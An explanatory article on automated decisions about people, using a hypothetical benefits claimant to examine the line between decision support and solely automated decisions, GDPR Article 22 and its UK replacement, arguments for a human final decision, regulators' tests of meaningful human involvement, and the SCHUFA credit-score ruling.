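# Automated decisions about people: keeping the final decision human and the reasons understandable

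## What is the difference between a system that supports a decision and one that makes it?

An automated decision system is software that produces a decision about a person, or a score or recommendation on which someone bases one. Tax authorities, banks, welfare offices and courts use such systems. Koulu (2020) observes in *Human Control over Automation* that some systems assist the people who used to do the work, while others automate the process completely. Software that informs a person who then decides provides decision support. If no person has a meaningful part in the outcome, the decision is solely automated. The two are harder to tell apart than their names suggest. For nearly half a century, legislators have tried to prevent decisions about people's rights and income from being solely automated, and to let the affected person find out the reasons for them.

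A hypothetical benefits office pays a monthly supplement to people on low wages and has bought software to find overpayments. One claimant, Marta, works irregular shifts in a warehouse and changed employers in the spring. Every month the software collects what she declared on her claim, what her employers reported to the tax authority, and how often she has moved. From this data it computes a score for the risk that the office is overpaying her. Marta's score is above the threshold the office has set, so the software issues a recommendation to suspend her payment. A caseworker, acting as reviewer, makes the decision by confirming or overriding the recommendation. The office then sends Marta a notice of the result, and she can appeal if she thinks it is wrong.

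People make choices all along this chain, including at steps where no official is present. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, sorts them into choices about whether to use an algorithm for a decision at all, how to produce its output, and what to do with that output. In the benefits office, somebody chose which records go in, and somebody set the threshold, quite possibly based on how many files the caseworkers could get through in a week. So "the computer decided" is never quite true. But none of those people was considering Marta's case. The caseworker is the only person who might look at it before the money stops, and that is the involvement that counts. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, argued similarly that if the law counted writing the program as human involvement, few or no decisions would be solely automated, and a rule against such decisions would have no practical effect.

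*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people also conflate in everyday speech. Marta's score is a prediction. "Suspend" is a recommendation, and it follows from the score only because the office attached that consequence to the threshold, when it could have attached a phone call instead. The caseworker's approval is the decision, and leaving Marta out of the payment run is its execution. Software can do all four, and an office can automate one more of them without changing the code that computes the score.

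### What happens when no official does anything

Suppose that the supplement keeps going out until a caseworker signs the suspension. The caseworker opens the file, notices that two employers have reported the same wages, and overrides the recommendation. If the caseworker is ill that week, Marta still gets paid. This is decision support, which people can choose not to use. In some fields, they mostly don't use it. Meyer cites a review of clinical decision support in which practitioners used the system in an average of only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

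Because of a backlog, the office changes one setting so that a recommendation takes effect by default after five working days unless a caseworker stops it. The data, the score, the threshold and the caseworker's power to override stay the same, but Marta now loses her supplement if the caseworker is ill for a week.

With one more change, the suspension takes effect immediately, and a caseworker finds out only if Marta appeals. The software now makes the decision, because people contributed only before her case arose or after her money had stopped.

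A quick way to classify a real system is to ask what would happen to the affected person if every official stayed at home. This is only a first cut, because a system that supports decisions can come to make them without any change of settings. A caseworker with two hundred recommendations to review in one afternoon may confirm them all unread. Bygrave would count the resulting decisions as solely automated even though they carry an official's name, since nobody actively assessed the output first. Courts and regulators have since developed tests of meaningful involvement along these lines. Another problem, which Barot (2024) points out in *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, written for the French data protection authority, is that such systems often give users nothing with which to assess a suggestion. Barot adds that people can end up handing over part of the judgment as well as the routine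 work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, makes this worse.

This suggests that the difference is mostly one of degree, and a French decree treats it that way. The decree, published in the Journal officiel (2017), the French government gazette, in March 2017, requires public authorities to tell anyone who asks how much and in what way an algorithm contributed to an individual decision. The answer must be intelligible and leave out legally protected secrets.

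### Queues

The office could also use scores to sort new claims without recommending a decision. Low-risk claims would go to a fast queue, where a clerk approves them within days, and the rest to a slow queue, where staff ask for more documents and the wait lasts months. Officially, a person would still decide every claim. But a claimant in the slow queue may miss a deadline for a document, or borrow money and give up on the claim, and then the office never has to refuse her. The clerk has little reason to check claims in the fast queue closely, so the sorting more or less settles those outcomes too.

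Sorting people into a queue may itself be a decision. Bygrave noted early that plans, suggestions and advice can prepare the way for a formal decision or "head off" that decision altogether. On his account, something called advice can still fall under the law, but it must bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it. By that reasoning, a queue looks much like a decision if staff routinely follow it, but not if they freely reorder it. A decision can also affect people significantly without visibly changing their situation. Bygrave's example is a psychometric test after which none of the applicants is offered a job.

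Sorting is also hard to notice from outside. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reports that German tax offices use risk-management systems to single out cases for further review, and that the German Tax Code keeps the workings secret so that taxpayers cannot learn to evade them. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but a taxpayer under review may have no way of learning why they were selected.

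### Written rules and learned patterns

The benefits office runs a second program, which works out how much each claimant should get. Officials wrote its rules, and programmers turned them into code. One rule reduces the supplement by half of any household income above the limit. When this program cuts Marta's payment, a clerk can point to the rule and the income figure. If the figure is wrong, Marta can bring a payslip.

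Her risk score, by contrast, comes from a formula that a program learned from old cases. Developers gave the program several years of cases, each labeled with whether investigators had found an overpayment, and it adjusted the formula until the output fitted the labels as closely as it could. Nobody wrote a rule that a new employer and two addresses in one year are suspicious. The formula may combine dozens of inputs that each move the score a little, and the same input can raise one claimant's score and lower another's, depending on the rest of the record.

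That makes it harder to say why Marta's score is high. The answer is that people with records like hers turned out to be overpaid more often than others, and she can hardly dispute that resemblance the way she could dispute an income figure. Bygrave splits profiling into inferring a profile from data and then treating a person according to it. A Council of Europe report likewise defines a profile as data characterising a category of individuals, to be applied to an individual. Even a complete account of the arithmetic would therefore describe a category. The caseworker who suspends Marta's payment needs a reason that concerns her, such as wages she did not declare.

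Meyer notes that data never fully represents reality because people record only parts of it. In the benefits office, the old cases have labels only for claimants whom investigators chose to look into, so the formula partly reproduces the investigators' habits of suspicion.

A learned formula with five inputs can be easier to follow than a benefits code with thousands of interacting rules, and a programmer can mistranslate a written rule into code for everybody at once. Still, when the rules are written down, people can check the result against the text.

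### Decisions with legal effect

Some automated outputs deserve less concern than others. Koulu contrasts curating search results with deciding on refugee status or citizenship, where decisions have enforceable consequences and must show the coherence, legitimacy and respect for the rule of law that people expect of a legal system. The weightier kind is usually called a decision with legal effect, which Bygrave defines as one that can change or settle, even partly, what the law entitles a person to or requires of them.

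A visa refusal fits because it bars someone from entering a country. A tax assessment creates a debt. Withdrawing a taxi licence makes it unlawful for the driver to continue the same work, and a bail decision settles whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. (Researchers also have high hopes for decision support in bail cases; Meyer cites work suggesting that algorithms could greatly reduce crime or jailing.) Suspending Marta's supplement also fits, because it stops a payment she was legally entitled to.

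EU law also covers decisions that significantly affect a person without changing their legal position, but it is less clear which decisions qualify. Bygrave, writing about the 1995 version of the rule, concluded that the consequences had to be significantly adverse. The European Commission apparently thought that sending a brochure to people selected by a computer did not meet this threshold. Bygrave thought that a website charging some visitors more than others based on their profiles might meet it.

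### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The legal rule is older than most of the systems it now applies to. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government wanted to combine everything it held on each citizen under a single identifier in a database named SAFARI. The scandal led to the data protection law of 1978, which French legislators wrote mostly for a future they imagined. Djeffal, who traces the rule from there, finds that they had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", though they acknowledged that human decisions were fallible too.

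Article 2 of the 1978 law prohibited administrative and private decisions that involved assessing human behaviour if their sole basis was an automated process that defined the person's profile or personality. Court decisions could not be based even partly on such a process, which Djeffal reads as outlawing decision support for judges. From the beginning, then, the statute distinguished between supporting a decision and making it, but the legislators did not rely on that distinction for courts. Morocco later copied the two-tier scheme almost word for word, and Barot reports that French law still excludes court decisions based on automated processing.

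Few other countries followed until the EU took up the idea. In the early 1990s, the Commission gave two reasons for the rule. The first was that people would lose any influence over institutions that made decisions about them from their "data shadow" alone. The second was that a computer's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The second reason fits the rule poorly, because it concerns an official who relies on a computer, and a rule about decisions made without any official does not obviously cover that case.

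Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive kept the narrower scope. It required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. When the EU was replacing the directive, the European Parliament tried to widen the rule. Its 2014 text would have barred profiling measures with such effects if they were based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, which would have covered many decisions that a person had signed off. The words "or predominantly" were dropped during the negotiations.

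*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR. The first paragraph of Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." that produces legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, for decisions under a law with suitable safeguards, and for explicit consent.

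Article 22 can be read in several ways. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", but doesn't specify how much intervention would change that. Djeffal reports that lawyers have also disagreed over whether Article 22 forbids such decisions outright or only gives people a right to invoke. If it is only a right, an office may suspend Marta's payment automatically, and it would be up to her to object. The text also no longer includes the 1995 condition about evaluating personal aspects, although some commentators would read it back in. On their view, the rule might cover the program that scores Marta but not the one that merely calculates her supplement.

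The 2016 text of Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but it may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). Member states resisted, and in April a compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that they agreed their position on the whole package in October. Talks cannot start until the Parliament also has a position, which Rudl (2026) expects in February 2027 in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The United Kingdom, which inherited the GDPR, has already replaced the article with four new ones, 22A to 22D (EdLaw, *Automated individual decision-making*).

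## Why should a person take the final decision?

The plainest demands for a human decision come from ethical declarations, which are not binding. The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), drawn up jointly by citizens, experts and officials, covers any decision that affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation. Its ninth principle says that a human being must take the final decision "where time and circumstance permit", and that it should be "free and informed". Marta's caseworker would therefore have to decide before her supplement stops, and would have to read the recommendation first for the decision to be informed. The office could still argue that time did not permit this because of its backlog. The declaration allows no such exception for a decision to kill, which people must always take themselves.

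UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reserves fewer decisions for people. Its General Conference adopted the text in November 2021, and states apply it voluntarily. It calls for "final human determination" where the effects of a decision are irreversible or hard to reverse, or where life and death may be at stake. Otherwise people may cede control to a system "in limited contexts". Whether Marta's case qualifies depends on what counts as hard to reverse. The office can pay her the missing months later, but it can't get her flat back if she has lost it. UNESCO also wants anyone whose rights a decision affects to have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a member of staff who can correct the decision. That person would get involved only after the decision, and only if Marta asks. A 2018 draft of guidelines from EPIC, an American privacy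 organisation, would give everyone, whether they face a parking fine or deportation, a right to "a final determination made by a person", with no stated exceptions.

Green (2021) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight has become central to efforts worldwide to regulate government algorithms. Koulu finds, however, that legal scholars often treat human control as indispensable in itself without explaining why at any length. There are at least five separate arguments for human control, and they support different ways of arranging it.

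### Someone has to answer for the decision

If the office wrongly stops Marta's supplement, someone should have to explain the mistake, correct it and take the consequences. Nobody can sue a program or dismiss it. People often conclude from these two points that a person must take the decision. The Montréal Declaration states as a rule that only human beings can bear responsibility for decisions that stem from a system's recommendations. Koulu classes this as an instrumental reason for human control, since liability law needs a human being to hold liable.

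The conclusion doesn't follow, though. Somebody must answer for the suspension, but it need not be whoever approved the file. The head of the office could answer for it, or the office itself could, as happens when a clerk loses a form. UNESCO lets states assign responsibility to legal entities as well as to people. The Montréal Declaration leaves a gap, because it says it is unreasonable to blame the people who built or used a system if the system was reliable and they used it as intended. A system that is right in 99 cases out of 100 may well count as reliable, and the claimant in the remaining case would then have nobody to blame.

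Putting a person in charge can even make matters worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a human operator with little control over an automated system may take the blame for its failures. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. But a crumple zone protects the driver, while the operator protects the system at the operator's own expense. Elish's cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the equipment that had confused them.

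Marta's caseworker could easily end up in this position. Two hundred recommendations in a four-hour afternoon leave 72 seconds for each. If the suspension turns out to be wrong, the file will show the caseworker's name but not those of the manager who chose the threshold or the company that sold the software. So the need for an answerable person is a reason to have a person decide only if that person has the time, information and authority to reject a recommendation. Otherwise, the same need is a better argument for making the office liable.

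### Each case on its own facts

Marta's risk score depends on what happened to other people. This conflicts with an ideal that Binns (2022) calls individual justice in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. Under this ideal, each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal. Unlike the formula, a caseworker can act on a fact that nobody thought to make an input, such as Marta moving twice in a year to get away from a violent partner.

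Aristotle held that some human affairs do not allow correct general rules, and courts still take this idea seriously. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community (Huq 2020, *A Right to a Human Decision*). Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because they draw their authority from patterns in a population. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera argues that making such tools fairer or more accurate would not help, because punishing people on the basis of a prediction infringes their right to be treated as individuals. This objection is to prediction itself, so it also applies to a judge who forecasts reoffending by intuition.

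Officials also generalise. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 college freshmen. One was a formula that used only the student's rank in high school and score on an aptitude test. The other was the judgment of the university's counsellors, who also had interviews, personality tests and their own impressions. The formula did slightly better. Despite their extra information, the counsellors relied too heavily on rank and test score, which accounted for 49% of the variation in their predictions but only 31% of the variation in the grades.

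People also judge the same facts differently on different occasions. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire set in a world where algorithms are normal and human decision-makers are the risky new technology, cites real figures on this. When pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsy twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Software programmers' estimates of how long the same project would take differed by a median of 71%. Similar variation in a benefits office would make a claimant's income depend partly on who handled the claim.

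Binns acknowledges the tension between individual justice and consistency, and adds that an office that applies human judgment to only some cases distributes individual justice unevenly. A claimant who writes good letters may get a caseworker's full attention while a formula decides her neighbour's case.

Still, a caseworker, unlike the formula, can depart from the pattern. How much that matters depends on the law being applied. Huq points out that many rules fix in advance which facts count, so other facts about the person make no difference. The program that calculates Marta's supplement applies such a rule, and a caseworker who ignored the income limit out of pity would be breaking it. The argument for individual justice is much stronger where the law requires an official to weigh the circumstances.

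### A hearing from someone who can respond

People facing a serious decision usually want to tell their side of it. On this argument, Marta has a claim to be heard before or soon after the office acts against her. A hearing is worth having only if the listener can understand what she says and change the result. Software can consider only the data it was built to accept, so the listener has to be a person. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, traces this to legal procedure, where the personal encounter between the parties and a judge gives substance to the right to be heard. Koulu asks whether anyone can meaningfully encounter a machine. Unlike a concern with errors, the claim to be heard holds even when the hearing changes nothing. If the office files Marta's letter unopened, it wrongs her even if it was right about the overpayment.

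Huq doubts that taking part has this value for its own sake. In American criminal trials, the accused normally speaks through a lawyer, and many defendants find the procedure about as baffling as they would an algorithm, yet there is no real movement to simplify it for that reason. Huq also questions whether a human hearing is more dignified. An official in a busy welfare office may rank a claimant in minutes, air her failings and take a dislike to her, and some people would rather deal with an impersonal machine. Others hope a human will show them mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy. Huq suspects that the wish for human contact may be a habit the next generation will not share.

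The premise about software has also weakened since 2020, because a language model can now read Marta's letter, pick out a reason that no form asked for, and reply to it. If the office also lets the model restore her payment, she has a listener that can respond, and the remaining dispute is whether that listener must be human. Solove and Matsumi (2024) would say it must, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that, in their view, algorithms are not ready for and may never be. Huq, by contrast, comes close to calling the demand for a human an aesthetic preference.

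*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of what people think when they are affected by a decision or imagine that they are. Most of these studies compare a human decision-maker with a fully automated one, and participants usually judge the human fairer. They think a human can consider things that can't be quantified. They also expect a human to be easier to persuade, though this has more to do with getting the result they want than with fairness.

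Earlier results conflict on whether adding a person to an automated system makes it seem fairer. Two studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a system under human supervision. A person supervised every decision in one study and only those where the system had low confidence in the other. A third study, by Nagtegaal, found that having an official evaluate the system's advice could make the procedure seem fairer for simple tasks.

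Yurrita and colleagues studied how people judge decisions made with a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists. Then they showed 223 people online a scenario in which a municipality used either full automation or a person together with a system. They also varied whether the system followed written rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data was public. Participants rated the person and system together as more able and more benevolent than full automation, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity in the combination. Those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also found the process fairer. The kind of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own.

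The result suggests that people value having a person involved, but they were judging a described decision, and nobody lost a rental. Marta could read the same description on her notice even when her caseworker had confirmed the suspension without reading it. An office could therefore raise such ratings without improving anything else.

### The law gave the power to an official

Suppose the benefits statute allows "an authorised officer" to suspend a payment if it appears that the claimant was overpaid. The legislature has given this power, along with duties about how to use it, to a particular kind of person. If software suspends Marta's supplement, it exercises a public power over her that the legislature never gave it. Koulu describes it as a deep feature of legal systems that they assign both the power and the responsibility to a human decision-maker. The official's discretion allows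 rules to be applied with common sense and proportion, and helps prevent gross miscarriages of justice. Koulu also reports the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's argument that slowness can be useful, because the pauses and redundancies of court procedure may give the decision-maker room to think.

But a legislature can remove this objection by amending its statutes to replace "an authorised officer" with "an officer or an approved system", and some have passed laws that allow automated decisions. The argument therefore shows who must approve automation, but not whether they should. John Danaher, a philosopher whom Koulu quotes, makes a version of the objection that no amendment would answer. He holds that a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and comprehend it, and authorising a procedure does not make it comprehensible. But people might be able to take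 part in a procedure and understand it even if no official makes the final decision in each case.

Discretion also raises the question of which official holds the power. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service that uses an algorithm to recommend training for job seekers. Those in charge choose the algorithm to serve a public goal, such as reducing unemployment among women, and counsellors in each district take the final decisions. If nothing constrains the counsellors, those who set the goal cannot control whether the service pursues it. One counsellor may send the people with the best prospects on courses, and another those with the worst. In the paper's simulations on a standard dataset, such overrides had a significant impact even when the reviewer could change only a limited number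 of recommendations. A reviewer's freedom to depart from the system can therefore undo a policy that voters chose, although in some cases the legislature intended reviewers to have that freedom.

### People correct the machine's mistakes

The most common argument for having a person take the final decision is that systems make mistakes, and that a reviewer can recognise them and will correct more decisions than they make worse. It is also the argument most open to challenge. Systems do make mistakes, but whether reviewers can recognise them and improve decisions overall is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between offices. Doubts first arose from comparisons of officials and programs working separately, but the direct evidence comes from experiments on reviewers.

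The best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), concerns bail. It used the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the researchers trained a program to predict missed court dates from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

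Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The researchers could work around this because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because they knew how those people had behaved. The program then picked the riskiest of them to jail until it was jailing as large a share as a stricter judge did, and the researchers compared the results.

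In the simulation, using the program could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%.

These differences are large, and the program was simple by today's standards, but no judge used it. The study shows what might have happened if a program had replaced the judges, and it provides little evidence about how judges would decide when reviewing a program's recommendations. The judges may also have had aims that the outcome did not capture, such as letting a defendant keep a job, though the researchers still found gains when they checked other outcomes, including violent crime. Even with a better forecast, somebody has to decide how much risk justifies locking up a person whom no court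 has convicted.

Huq cites two studies in which predictions of reoffending became less accurate when probation officers overrode a statistical risk assessment. Huq also points to the US federal sentencing guidelines, which used to work much like a simple algorithm, turning facts about the crime and the offender into a range of sentences that was binding on the judge. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, doubling by one estimate, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

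If reviewers turn out to make more decisions worse than better, some of the other arguments still hold. Marta's claim to a hearing and the argument from individual justice never depended on better results overall. The officer named in the statute also keeps the power to decide until the legislature changes the statute. The argument from answerability is weakened most, because an official who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one has only nominal control, and Elish warned against blaming such an official. Anyone who relies on the remaining arguments must also accept that more claimants will wrongly lose their money so that a person can decide each case.

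### A right to a better machine decision

Huq thinks this drawback is too great. Because people design every system and choose its data, Huq takes a right to a human decision to mean a right to human judgment at a particular moment, after the system has classified the person. Huq considers only decisions that a machine could plausibly take, which are those that officials make in large numbers and for which they have enough past data to predict well. Welfare, bail and sentencing decisions qualify, but many matters that now go to trial do not, and Huq accepts that people could legitimately complain if a machine decided a question of causation or moral judgment.

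Within those limits, Huq tests four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasons and treat people as individuals, and harm to society at large. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right. On the duty to give reasons, for example, Huq observes that officials often give none. The Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation, and legislatures change people's lives by statute without having to justify themselves to each person affected.

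The hardest case for this position comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, whom Huq cites. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should have access to such a person.

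Huq answers that a right for the Catherine Taylors would also serve people whom the system had refused correctly, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors. Both would appeal, and the official could not easily tell them apart. Who appeals would probably depend more on money, education and social class than on the strength of the case. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay for Psyche, Huq imagines wealthy parents contesting their children's low but deserved grades. If flawed human reviewers give in, more grades will be wrong. Wrongly reversing a refusal can also harm other people, since the money could have gone to a needier applicant and a defendant released on appeal may commit a violent crime. Restricting appeals to people just over the threshold would reduce the number of cases but would not solve these problems.

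Appeals may also delay repairs, because correcting a repeated mistake for the people who complain takes time and money that the office could spend on fixing the system for everyone. Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would cover concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. Huq uses "well-calibrated" broadly, to mean that the system is sound. In the narrower statistical sense, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the claimants it gives a 30% risk of overpayment were overpaid. Under Huq's proposed right, Taylor would have to complain that the background check was a bad system, not just that it got her case wrong.

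The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* welcomes the proposal and widens it into a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. It suggests that the public may stop preferring human decisions and may come to demand automated ones. If accuracy is what matters, it seems people should also have a right to an automated decision wherever a machine is more accurate.

Solove and Matsumi share Huq's low opinion of human review but draw a different conclusion. They argue that automation tends to favour what people can quantify over what they can't, and that this changes the nature of the decision. If so, comparing error rates is only partly relevant, because the official and the machine are doing different tasks. A bail program that predicts court attendance very well may be better at a narrower task than the one judges perform. This argument supports leaving some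 decisions entirely to people more than it supports having a person review a machine's decisions.

Huq's evidence on overrides is also limited to predictions, such as whether an offender will reoffend, which people are poor at making. Taylor's flag was a mistake about the facts, and so was Marta's score if it was high because two employers had reported the same wages. A clerk can check the facts with a payslip and a phone call. Probation officers didn't predict better than a formula, but that gives little reason to think clerks are bad at such checks. Huq would prefer the office to fix how it matches employers' reports, which would help every claimant who changes jobs. The office should do that, but Marta would still need someone with the power to restore this month's payment.

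## When does a decision count in law as taken by a person?

If software alone suspends Marta's supplement, EU law forbids the suspension unless an exception applies, and UK law requires safeguards. Neither rule applies if her caseworker took the decision, so it matters whether the caseworker was really involved. The UK Parliament wrote this test into statute in 2025. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

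Parliament did not define "meaningful". It said only that anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Regulators have been more specific. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities adopted joint guidelines, which call for a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, breaks this down further. The Dutch regulator, the AP, consulted on its own guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which drew on the joint guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and the experience of AP staff. In March 2026 the UK regulator, the ICO, published a draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The ICO expected to finish it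 in winter 2026, according to the list of guidance in development on its *Technology* page. Judges may disagree with any of these documents, but so far few have had the chance to do so.

### What the reviewer needs

The ICO requires a person to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while that person can still change it. A caseworker who learns only from Marta's appeal that her payments have stopped is therefore involved too late. The ICO, like Bygrave, also doesn't count people who merely designed the system. If an office lets recommendations take effect after five working days unless somebody stops them, a person decides only the files that a caseworker reviews in time, and the software decides the rest. The ICO rejects spot checks for the same reason, since they leave some claimants' files unreviewed. The AEPD adds that some decisions take effect too fast for anybody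 to step in, such as one that keeps a passenger off a flight.

The caseworker also needs the authority to change the result. In the AEPD's example, an inmate applies for parole. The report on the inmate includes a computed risk of reoffending, and a judge decides. A prison officer who handles the case can't change the prediction or the decision, so the officer's role doesn't count as human involvement in the decision. Formal authority may not be enough, because the AEPD also looks for pressure on the reviewer, such as a cap on the number of overrides or a penalty for making them. Suppose Marta's caseworker can confirm a suspension with one click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature to override one. That probably wouldn't fail the test by itself, but it would be evidence against the office.

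A competent reviewer needs to understand the system as well as benefits law. The ICO wants reviewers to have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and the AEPD wants a specialist in the relevant field to review an automated medical diagnosis. A caseworker hardly needs to know how the program fitted its formula to old cases, but will miss the mistake in Marta's file without knowing that a change of employer can make the same wages appear twice. Profiling makes review harder because, as the ICO observes, reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge a profile. This helps to explain why Article 22A singles profiling out.

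If the caseworker's screen shows only a score and the word "suspend", the caseworker can agree or disagree but has nothing to assess. The ICO expects the reviewer to consider the data and factors behind the decision. The AEPD also includes facts the system did not use, if the reviewer thinks they matter in the case. For Marta, these would include her payslips and the reason she moved twice.

A caseworker can have all of this and still not examine the case. The 2018 guidelines treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's profiles without any actual influence on the result. The obvious thing to check is how much time the reviewer has. The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which it calculates would mean reading 21 pages a minute. Marta's caseworker, with 72 seconds a file, is not much better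 off. By contrast, the ICO accepts that a person has taken the decision when a personnel manager gets an alert from the clocking-in system about an employee's lateness, reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

Proving that somebody considered a file is difficult. The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved. The final Dutch guidance of July 2025 also calls for monitoring through measures such as the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Override rates are easy to collect, but they don't show whether reviewers rejected the right recommendations. If 10 of 200 recommendations are wrong, a careful caseworker who finds them all has an override rate of 5%. So does a colleague who skims the files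 and rejects ten recommendations because the claimants wrote the most moving letters. A rate of zero over thousands of files is more informative, because it means either that the system is nearly perfect or that nobody is reviewing it.

The ICO's draft does not count every automated result as a decision by the system. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software turns the others away, the ICO considers that a person made the decision when setting the rule. On that reasoning, the program that cuts Marta's supplement by half of any income above the limit may not be making a decision, because officials wrote the rule. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which does not count designers as involved in a decision because they finish their work long before anyone's case arises. The two positions are consistent only where the rule leaves nothing to evaluate.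 Even a simple rule can go wrong for someone with irregular shifts, for instance if it spreads a good month's pay over several bad ones. If that happened to Marta, she would lose money without anyone looking at her case, and Article 22A might not cover her.

### Rejected by a click

Recruitment shows how the test applies. Employers commonly buy tools that analyse written applications and skills tests and give each candidate a score for "fit". The ICO asked employers how they used these tools for the report that contains *Meaningful human involvement*. Most thought they were using decision support, because a hiring manager looked at a dashboard and picked who would go through. The ICO concluded from the evidence that in practice they were making solely automated decisions.

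In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score and can open every candidate's answers, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. The candidate who got the job may therefore have had a human decision while another applicant for the same post had an automated one. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

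This test is more demanding than asking whether the employer has a human process, because it requires attention to the candidates whose applications the tool is supposed to save the manager from reading. The ICO accepts that employers buy these products to reduce human work. It allows them either to have someone consider every candidate, or to admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards.

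Employers in the EU may soon face similar questions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's regulators, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* describes how hard it is to tell who really decides when a recruiter can reject someone instantly but seldom finds grounds to overrule the software.

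### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an earlier stage of the process, the calculation of a credit score, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions.

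An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself fall under Article 22. The article applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The effects were harder to establish, because SCHUFA supplied the score but lenders decided whether to grant the loans. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates the score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

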